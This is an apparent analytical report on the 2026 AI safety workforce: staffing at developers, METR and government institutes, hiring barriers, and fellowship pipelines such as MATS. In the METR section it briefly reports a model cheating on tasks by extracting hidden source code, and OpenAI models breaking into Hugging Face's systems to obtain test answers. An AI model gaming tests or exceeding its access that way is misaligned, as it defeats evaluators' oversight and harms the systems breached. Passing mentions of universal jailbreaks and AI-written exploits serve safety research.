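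The table also misses much of the commercial red-teaming market. It lists four companies under AI security: Realm Labs, with 6 FTEs, and Lakera, Virtue AI and Gray Swan AI, with 3 each. The fifth entry in that category, Palisade Research, is a nonprofit. EquiStamp and Booz Allen are missing altogether, and conventional security firms with a few people who attack language models would be missing too.

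### Safety and security staff inside the developers

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson separately estimated how many people work on safety at the leading developers. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the number as roughly 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

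McAleese had 85 people at three of those companies and none at xAI. Six months of hiring cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The difference is starkest for OpenAI, which has 15 FTEs in McAleese's table and about 200 safety staff in the figures Mentat reports. Both numbers could be right, because McAleese set out to count teams that do technical safety research full-time, and a count of 200 would probably include people who write usage policies, filter harmful requests or run routine tests before a release. But Olson does not disclose a method and the figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than McAleese's table, whose entries anyone can check.

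The choice of definition decides how much of the field appears to work for developers:

- With McAleese's figures throughout, developers have 90 of 604 people, or 15%.
- With Olson's figures for her four companies and McAleese's for everyone else, they have 378 of 892, or 42%.

The second share is too high, because it applies the looser definition only to developers. Applying it to universities and security firms would raise the count outside the developers too. Still, OpenAI alone may have three times as many people in some kind of safety role as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce had together.

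People who work on model security are harder to count than safety researchers. McAleese's criterion excludes engineers who protect a developer's model weights from theft, unless they also do safety research. Developers seem to want such people badly. In a recent analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board, which lists jobs its staff consider useful for tackling major world problems, nearly half of the vacancies at AI developers called for information security skills. The board is hand-picked and therefore a poor sample of the whole labour market, but that share is far higher than the 3% of FTEs listed under AI security in McAleese's table. The people best placed to judge whether a rival or a foreign government could steal a model may mostly work for the companies that own the models.

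Safety staff could also become a smaller share of developers' workforces even as their number grows. According to Mentat, news came shortly after Olson's column that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount during 2026. Its safety staff would have to grow at the same rate to keep their share.

### Pay and hiring at METR

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022, says it can raise the money to grow but cannot find enough talent. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, relays Business Insider's reporting from a visit to METR's Berkeley office in the summer of 2026. METR had 35 staff and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, and Barnes wanted to make the team several times larger.

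If METR paid all 35 people its top advertised salary, it would spend about $18 million a year, a small sum in a field where individual companies spend billions on computing.

METR's growth also fits her account. An old METR job advert, *Head of People*, put the team at about 20. McAleese estimated its size at 31 in 2025, and by August 2026 it had reached 35. That is a rise of about 13% in roughly a year, slower than the growth he estimated for technical AI safety as a whole. The comparison is rough because his figure for METR was an outside estimate of full-time equivalents.

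The shortage also depends on how selective METR is. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. Plenty of people want to enter the field, and many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Experienced researchers who can run a project without much supervision and people who can manage newcomers are much scarcer. A nonprofit with 35 staff can take on only a limited number of beginners at once, even if it can afford their salaries.

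A lack of staff limits how much METR can investigate. Its staff page lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model cheated repeatedly on hard tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code to find the answers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI then invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate. METR also has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that a lack of people limited how many questions the team could study, especially about models' internal reasoning, and would like the whole field to be ten times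 larger.

METR's main disadvantage in hiring is that it doesn't offer stock. It describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and its president, Chris Painter, said that its pay was similar to the companies' but came without shares. The shares in a developer's offer usually vest over several years, meaning that employees gradually come to own them. If a researcher joined a developer with $1 million of stock vesting in four equal yearly parts, moving to an evaluator at the same salary after ten months would mean giving up all of it. Moving after a year would mean giving up $750,000, or considerably more if the company's value had risen.

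Stock is therefore most effective at retaining people whose shares are rising in value, which could be nearly everyone at a successful developer. It can also draw staff away from evaluators, because a METR researcher who moves to a developer could keep a similar salary and gain shares.

Some people leave before their equity vests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over AI safety in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a rise in the company's valuation. His case is weak evidence about how much stock matters in general, since people who stay for their shares seldom say so.

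### Moves from developers to evaluators

Joe Benton and Josh Engels left large developers for METR at about the same time. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, and Engels came from Google DeepMind. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported both moves into independent safety research. METR now lists Engels among its technical staff.

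Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gives reasons for moving to METR that have little to do with pay. He wanted to show that independent checks are possible. He argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that many conscientious colleagues feel trapped because they risk contributing to enormous harm but expect less careful people to replace them if they stop. He also thinks the public will not support slowing AI down while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is advancing, and writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

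When two specialists leave Google or Anthropic for an organisation with 25 technical staff, they add substantially to its expertise, while the company loses only a small share of its own. Such moves don't increase the number of specialists in the world, but they allow more of them to publish findings that a developer might dislike. Former employees also know how a company runs its internal tests, which should help them ask for the right records, but they lose their daily access to unreleased models. They may not judge their former employer impartially, which is a separate problem.

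A resignation from a developer adds to outside testing only if the person joins an evaluator. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a team at Anthropic researching safeguards, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) reported that the letter did not say why he was leaving. Anthropic said he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. Headlines about departing safety leaders can therefore exaggerate how much senior expertise a company has lost, and they give little information about how much of it has moved to other organizations.

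Evaluators also recruit from other nonprofits. Ryan Greenblatt, long a leading researcher at Redwood Research, is now on METR's technical staff. Accounts differ on how often this happens. Someone involved in METR's hiring said that only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining, and that METR tries not to pull people away from other good work. A critic recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had spent four to eight years around the field. They could both be right, because someone can spend years on grants, short projects or policy work without having a full-time technical job. If the critic's description is more accurate, METR's growth partly draws people away from other groups that could check developers' work.

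Painter expects clear regulation to bring more company staff to METR, and believes the field could then grow very quickly. METR would benefit from such rules, which is a reason to discount his forecast somewhat, but some company employees do seem sympathetic. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than humans can control it. Many of them may never have tested models, and signing a letter is far easier than giving up stock. But if just 2% of them were qualified and willing to move, METR could double its technical staff.

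## How many testers governments have

The British government has more technical staff working on AI risks than METR, Apollo Research and Transluce put together. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has over 100 of them. *Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advert from the institute, lists a total staff of about 200, including policy, operations and national security roles.

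McAleese estimated in 2025 that AISI had only 50people, or 8% of the field. Some of the difference is probably due to growth, and some to the usual error in counting staff from outside an organization. With 100 technical staff, AISI's share would be about 13% to 15%.

Its American counterpart publishes no headcount. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story in ABC News, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British AISI's. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million.

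| Body | Technical staff | Budget | Legal standing | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | over 100 (2026) | about £60 million a year (November 2026), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | part of a ministry; cannot compel developers | yes, if developers agree |
| US: CAISSI | no published figure | $10 million a year (November 2026) | part of the Commerce Department; no law of its own as of June 2026 | yes, if developers agree |
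| EU: AI Office | — | — | part of the European Commission; can demand information and access under the AI Act | — |
| Canada | — | C$50 million over five years (announced 2024) | government institute, launched 2024 | — |
| Japan | — | — | hosted by a public IT agency since 2024 | — |
| Singapore | — | — | hosted by a university research centre since 2024 | — |
| South Korea | — | — | hosted by a public research institute since 2024 | — |
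| France | — | — | links existing state bodies, since 2025 | — |
| India | — | — | network of universities and other partners, announced 2025 | — |
| China | — | — | network of existing institutions, since 2025 | — |

A dash means the figure is missing, not zero. Too much data is missing to rank the smaller institutes from this table. Several borrow staff from a host organisation, so even a published headcount would be hard to compare with AISI's.

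Staff and legal power do not go together. AISI has testers but relies on the goodwill of developers, and changing that would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission request documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that refuse. Enforcement is due to start in August 2026, but the EU's AI Office buys in at least some of its expertise, for example from METR.

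### How Britain built its team

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute was competing with developers for staff, and ordinary civil service recruitment was too slow to hire them. People in this field normally start work one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates government hiring in Britain, where the law generally requires departments to appoint on merit after a fair and open competition.

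In 2024, AISI asked the Commission for a way around that requirement. Its department argued that the team had an urgent goal and that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government. The law already allowed exceptions, but a department usually has to request them for one named person at a time. The Commission instead tried out "Class Approvals", which gave AISI permission to make a small number of appointments, within set limits, before it had identified the people. Candidates still faced several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report on whom it hired. After a period of satisfactory reports, the Commission raised the number of exceptions and then offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

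The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior AISI appointments made this way between roughly April and October 2025. They include heads of testing and alignment and a chief information security officer, but also two people titled simply "Research Engineer" and two titled "Software Engineer". Pay Band 2 is normally the grade of a director in a government department. The Commission's records use the band for a person's salary, the grade of their role or both, so AISI could apparently pay an engineer like a director without giving them a director's job.

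AISI advertised its director's post at £100,000 to £162,500, the closest thing to a pay exception in the official records. The top of that range is about $218,000, less than half of METR's highest advertised salary.

All 15 appointments were temporary, and each approval lasts 24 months. Everyone else on the list, whatever their department, was on secondment from another employer. AISI's first approvals expire in April 2027, and by October 2027 the institute will have to renew, replace or find permanent posts for much of this group. The arrangement brought people in quickly but created a retention problem two years later.

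AISI has other ways to attract people who could earn more elsewhere. It says its structure lets it "operate like a startup" within government, and it offers substantial computing resources and priority access to leading models. Its staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by AISI's director at the time, reports that the team had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, which is more than one a month since the institute opened. AISI's testers therefore get regular practice on systems that most university researchers never see before release. If AISI stopped receiving these models, it would lose much of its work and probably one of the best reasons to join.

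People who have worked at AISI say they had to redesign hiring before they could do much else. Jade Leung, then the government's chief technology adviser for AISI, credited the Commission's process with enabling it to "compete successfully for highly technical, globally sought-after talent." Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser now at the Constellation Institute, is less satisfied. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he says that safety headcount at public institutions grows more slowly than private AI research, and that government capacity has to grow faster. METR's founder goes further than either of them, saying that money is plentiful and people are the only constraint.

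AISI's job board is weak evidence either way. It recently had eight listings, four of which were open invitations to express interest rather than specific vacancies. Since AISI keeps such invitations open, it presumably hires good people when it can find them, but the board does not show how long any post has been empty.

### What keeps specialists out of government

Pay is a barrier, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI recruited well despite offering less than the private sector. Wallich complains mostly about rules that would remain if salaries rose. Rigid promotion structures frustrate people, who may have to wait for a grade or a management post before their pay reflects their skill. He also thinks that name-blind applications and standardised interview panels, which are meant to make hiring fairer, can make it harder to spot unusual technical talent. A panel without a specialist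 may not recognise that an applicant with few formal credentials wrote a tool widely used in the field.

Security clearance causes a different problem, because it can restrict people after they are hired. Wallich says slow, restrictive vetting can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. AISI recruits worldwide, so this affects the people its hiring exceptions were meant to bring in. For example, a biologist who moved to London last year might test how much a model helps with dangerous pathogens, but be unable to attend the meeting where officials compare the result with intelligence about who might use the model that way.

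Nationality rules at the AI Security Institute vary by post. The director's job was open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and several groups of European and Turkish nationals. Americans had no general route, although the United States has more safety researchers than any other country. The institute has told applicants for other roles that it may be able to hire people of any nationality. The restrictions probably matter less for running tests than for leading the institute or working with intelligence agencies.

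The evidence for these barriers is British, but other countries have their own versions of them. The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, describes the underlying problem in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, which gives AI as the example of a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

### Changes of political priority in Washington

The American centre shows how much a testing institute depends on the government of the day. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been acting director since. ABC News reports that the centre has lost other staff and stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress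 began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both could happen, but a bigger budget would not help outsiders much if the results stayed private.

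Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an opinion piece from October, calls for the government to rebuild its expertise. Official figures partly support its argument, since they show that the federal AI security centre is very small, but they don't show that it is shrinking. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At METR's top advertised salary, that would pay for fewer than 20 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre has no published headcount, so outsiders can't check how many specialists have left or whether it has replaced them. The reports of departures and the loss of two directors in four months are better evidence of weakening than the budget.

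In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire, and withdrew that too. If the cap stays, the centre could have money for specialists it isn't allowed to hire.

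British spending is growing faster. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The annual increase depends on how many years the money has to cover, but even over four years it would be £30 million, half the budget implied by the Associated Press comparison.

AISI has also had turnover at the top, but in its case funding and staff kept growing. Beaumont had been director for only a few months when he wrote his review in December 2025, and the post was being advertised by June 2026. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new role for Leung, who also became security adviser to a government AI taskforce. By November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running the institute.

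A government with few testers can pay a company to build tests. CAISSI did this with Scale AI, which builds testing and evaluation tools, under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale had the capacity to write good tests. Their first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months later. It has 600 questions whose answers could help with either harmless or dangerous chemistry, which makes it harder than a test made up of openly malicious requests.

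Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use, and their willingness to answer did not vary with the balance of risk and benefit. The test is useful, and keeping the questions secret should stop developers from training on them, but the government still relies on a contractor's specialists for the next test as well. Scale's head of policy said the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about. That would widen coverage, but Scale was also trying to sell its services.

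### What AISI can test and what it has to ask for

AISI's comparison of open and closed models shows what a government can do with its own team. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so governments want to know how soon such models will match the best closed ones. AISI tested both kinds on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

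If a closed model can carry out a serious attack today, officials can expect an open model with similar cyber abilities in perhaps half a year, and should use that time to fix the systems it could break. The estimate rests on two open models and on tests that may not resemble real attacks, so it is only a rough guide for planning. But AISI did not need a developer's approval to download the open models, and it could have run the closed ones after their public release.

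Other tests need a company's help. Beaumont describes joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse, which revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. Testers can look for these in a public product, but they find them earlier if they get the model before release. AISI has to ask companies for unreleased models, versions with the safeguards removed, and their own test results. Its research partnership with Google DeepMind includes shared data, and the British government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit them to work with AISI.

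These arrangements proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House wanted US agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. AISI may therefore have started to lose access before the request became public.

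The US government then backed down. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report of 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. Outside testers sometimes get less than a week with a model, so even a halt that short could cover the entire testing period for a release.

During those days AISI had as many specialists as before, and they were just as good. The US government had a much smaller testing centre, but it could still interrupt AISI's work because the developers were American, and hiring more people in London would not have changed that.

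British ministers have not yet asked Parliament for a power to compel access. The minister for AI told a parliamentary committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. A British law would help with companies that do business in Britain, but it might put them in an awkward position if the US government told them to do the opposite.

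### A few strong institutes or many small ones

Specialists are scarce enough that spreading them across many governments could leave every institute too small. AISI's job board lists posts in six teams, covering core technology, human influence, cyber and autonomous systems, chemistry and biology, alignment, and red-teaming. If ten countries divided 100 testers equally, each would have ten people to cover all six areas, and a single resignation could end a country's work on biological risk. Each institute would also need its own secure computers and its own agreement with every developer, and each would be one more place where a developer might fear theft.

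On this view, other countries do better to borrow expertise. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would open AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries. Several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, and an international network links the institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, which could limit how much help Britain can give.

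Countries without testers would have to rely on other people's findings, and events of the past year show why that is risky. The American centre's reports stopped appearing, and even members of Congress had to ask why. A government relying on AISI would have depended, for 17 days, on a decision made in Washington. The country that does the testing also chooses what to test first. A small country might care most about attacks on its own payment system, which may never be Britain's top priority.

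More basically, a government needs some expertise of its own to judge whether a borrowed evaluation is any good. If AISI reports that a model failed to complete a cyberattack, the government receiving the report has to ask how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and whether the safeguards were on. Asking these questions takes far fewer people than running the test, and some of them need not be specialists. Wallich helped develop training on frontier AI that has reached over 400 British civil servants.

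There is a good case for leaving the hardest tests to a few strong institutes, such as tests that need classified knowledge or weeks with an unreleased model. The case is much weaker for checking results afterwards. A team of five or ten people with Inspect and a modest computing budget could rerun published tests on GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights are public, and add tests of its own. It could test a closed model before release only if the developer gave it access. Another country's law or an additional tester would help secure that access only if the developer had something to lose by refusing.

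## How training programmes produce specialists and where graduates go

Most researchers seem to enter AI safety through short fellowships, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026). Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships in 2026 alone, more than three times McAleese's 2025 estimate of about 600 technical specialists in the field. Either many graduates go elsewhere or the field is much larger than McAleese estimated.

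The MATS fellowship has the fullest records of any programme. It had trained 446 fellows by early 2026 and counted 631 alumni by August.

### The first course

Trainees usually start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which has more than 10,000 alumni, runs online courses of 25 to 40 hours, taken in one intensive week or part-time. Getting a place should be easy, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a guide to the usual sequence of programmes.

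Most people who take a BlueDot Impact course don't seem to go on to work full-time on making AI go well. In an interview BlueDot published in October 2026, its co-founder, Dewi Erwan, estimated that two to three thousand people do this work full-time. Even if all of them had taken a BlueDot course, at least 70% of its alumni would be doing something else.

BlueDot also advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 graduates would be 2,500, about Erwan's estimate of the whole field's workforce, so "impactful" probably includes many roles outside AI safety. Thomas-Walters (2026) points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that BlueDot gives no definition, denominator or method for the figure.

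A 2022 course on AI alignment admitted 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. By early 2024 that number had risen to 123, or 36% of those admitted. But 85 of the 105 newcomers had written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, so the course may only have helped them enter it sooner.

ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, teaches technical skills and expects applicants to know Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Applicants who aren't admitted can work through its curriculum online for free. ML4Good runs shorter bootcamps for beginners. It typically gets 130 to 150 applications for each one, interviews about 40 people and takes around 20.

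After that, the *Roadmap* suggests a part-time research programme such as SPAR, which accepts about 20% of people who apply to several projects. These programmes are online and unpaid, so trainees can keep their jobs but have to do the research in the evenings and at weekends. The aim is a first publication, which may take several attempts.

### Selection for a full-time fellowship

Competition is much tougher for the full-time, paid fellowships. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026:

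| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | n/a |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 40% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

The largest group, 1,187 people, dropped out between the first screen and mentor review. At that stage a language model scored each application. For the empirical track, which had by far the most applicants, the formula was:

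Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS based half of the technical mark on machine learning engineering and divided the rest between software engineering and mathematics. It also reduced the research mark by up to 40% for anyone whose experience was in a different area. An excellent biologist would therefore start well behind someone who had already published on language models.

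Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application, 13 of them on questions for particular mentors, and getting a work test but no offer. Other programmes are at least as selective. The *Roadmap* reports that Anthropic took 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applicants in autumn 2025, and Pivotal, a smaller research fellowship, typically accepts about 3%. Yet Żurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for.

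Training programmes may be turning away people who could do the work. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. In three successive cohorts, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but were almost uncorrelated with the ratings. Only people who got in have ratings, and they tend to have similar test scores, so the test may be better at separating strong applicants from weak ones than this result suggests. Still, the choice between applicants near the cutoff looks close to arbitrary.

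Rejected applicants can reapply, and those who do get further on average than first-time applicants. They also face more competition, as applications rose from 878 to 2,210 in three cohorts, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

Most of these people already have a university education. In the cohort before summer 2026, 35% of MATS applicants had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 36% a master's and 28% a doctorate, while 2% had not been to college. The fellowships can be short partly because they build on years of university training in mathematics or computing. The universities' own contribution is hard to count, because a degree in machine learning does not show whether its holder can test a frontier model.

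### Research with a mentor

A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and the main programme normally lasts 12 weeks. Fellows work in Berkeley or London, or sometimes remotely, on a project that a mentor proposed or approved. Mentors come largely from developers and evaluators, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

The mentors are volunteers, and they choose the fellows. When a reader of Thomas-Walters's article suggested admitting fellows partly at random, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that mentors are the programme's main client and that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. Staff at developers and evaluators therefore have a large say in who gets trained, and the number of places depends on how many of them can spare the time.

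Some projects resemble the work of an outside evaluator. MATS describes one in which fellows built a test from 405 blockchain contracts that attackers had exploited. On contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, three models wrote exploits worth $4.6 million in total. To build such a test, fellows have to design the tasks, run the models and interpret the results.

Other fellows study interpretability, mathematical theory or policy and may never test a model. Żurek found very few programmes specifically for AI security. MATS now has a track on systems security, which includes protecting model weights. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a security bootcamp in San Francisco and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. These additions are small compared with the number of security vacancies at the developers.

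Few people seem to drop out during the research. MATS reports that 75 of 98 fellows in one 2025 cohort continued into an extension of about six months. Extensions can last up to a year. They matter because employers doubt that a three-month project is long enough to show whether a researcher can work well without close supervision.

### The first job

In late 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The main problem they described was a lack of senior staff. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations look for people who need hardly any supervision, and graduates of a three-month programme seldom qualify. Employers give more weight to a recommendation from a researcher they trust than to a publication or a job interview.

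AI is making this harder. Interviewees said that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

MATS followed up one group that had completed an extension in 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% had joined a technical safety organisation. A third were independent researchers, 22% were doing a PhD and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier developer, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and did. The percentages would fit a group of 18 people, in which case one more hire would have shifted them by about 6 percentage points.

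Anthropic's fellowship is a more direct route into a developer. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work there full-time. If that rate held for all 200, 70 would join Anthropic, twice METR's staff. Anthropic said in an advert for its security fellowship that over 40% of earlier fellows received an offer, so most of those who got one seem to have accepted.

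### What graduates do later

MATS long reported that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, a figure that originally covered people who had finished before 2025. By August 2026 it was reporting 75% for those who had finished before 2026. The later figure includes more recent graduates, some of whom may still have been looking for a job, so it does not show that alumni have started leaving the field faster.

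Graduates counted as "working in the field" can also be independent researchers living on grants. In a 2024 MATS survey, 72 alumni responded, 46% of those asked. MATS counted 78% of respondents as working in the field, made up of 49% with a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. Independent researchers may be very good, but they are unlikely to have agreements with developers for early access to models.

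Roughly a quarter of all alumni, 123 people, answered a later survey in the third quarter of 2025. Answering was voluntary, so people with good news were probably more likely to reply, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound. Most respondents had published something since the programme. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The survey is a poor guide to where alumni work, because its breakdown puts most respondents in nearly every cohort at both an AI safety organisation and a frontier developer.

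Clay (2026), in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, avoided survey response bias by checking 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, or about half of its alumni at the time. He estimated that around 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He warns against relying on this figure, because he produced it quickly with AI tools and without a formal definition of AI safety work. People who have left the field may also be less likely to list a fellowship on their profile. Some of the nine programmes train policy researchers or journalists, so their graduates could stay in the field without testing models.

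Clay put about 30 people, or 4.5%, at frontier developers outside the safety teams, but didn't say how many had joined the safety teams. MATS reports that more than 200 alumni work at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and the AI Security Institute, but doesn't separate the developers from the bodies that test them. These figures therefore cannot show whether fellowships mainly supply outside evaluators or the companies they evaluate.

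Some people also do more than one programme. Of the 647, 12.4% had done another fellowship earlier and 11.1% did one later. MATS tends to come last, with 15.1% arriving from another fellowship and 6.9% going on to one. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20.2% went on to another. These shares are probably too low, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

### Would they have entered anyway?

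Thomas-Walters checked 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with people who had not taken part. Only two gave the response rate for their surveys. LASR Labs, a London programme, claims that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and the Talos Fellowship claims 70% (58 of 83), but both figures come from recruitment or fundraising posts.

Some fellows would probably have entered the field without a training programme. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests strong motivation. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced 101 participants' careers before and after the camp, and warned that some who seemed to make a leap may not have needed the programme to do so.

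As a remedy, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people just above the admission cutoff with people just below it. If selection near the cutoff is close to arbitrary, the two groups should be similar at the start, and a later difference in their careers would be due to the fellowship. For example, MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, and it could check its own records in 2028 to see how many of them work in the field.

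This comparison would measure the effect only on borderline candidates, whereas someone who selects participants for ML4Good expects that the best three in a group of 15 will often achieve more than the other 12 combined. It would also need data from several programmes, because single cohorts are small. Kidd objects that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into the field faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. That is a reasonable aim, but measuring how long each group takes to find a first job would let the same comparison test whether MATS achieves it.

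### How fast the field could grow

A simple model connects these figures to the supply of specialists:

Next year's specialists = this year's specialists × (1 − exit rate) + graduates × share who stay

McAleese's estimate gives a starting stock of about 600. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, and three cohorts of 120 make 360 graduates. If 80% stay and 8% of existing specialists leave each year, the result is:

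600 × 0.92 + 360 × 0.80 = 552 + 288 = 840

The field would grow by 40% in a year. On these assumptions, 60 graduates a year, half of one MATS cohort, would be enough to replace everyone who leaves. The 8% is a guess, since nobody has published an exit rate for the field, but other inputs matter more:

| Change to the inputs | Next year's total | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 840 | 40% |
| 75% of graduates stay | 822 | 37% |
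| 49% stay (the share with jobs or internships in the 2024 survey) | 728 | 21% |
| 15% of specialists leave | 798 | 33% |
| 15% of fellows were already in the field | 797 | 33% |
| Half of fellows were already in the field | 696 | 16% |
| 2,000 graduates, from all technical fellowships | 2,152 | 259% |

The model double-counts fellows who were already in the field, so its total is too high. For example, a doctoral student might belong to a university group in McAleese's count, spend a summer at MATS and then return to the group. The model includes that student in both the 552 existing specialists and the 288 new ones, although the field has gained nobody. Multiplying the number of graduates by the share who were new to the field corrects this.

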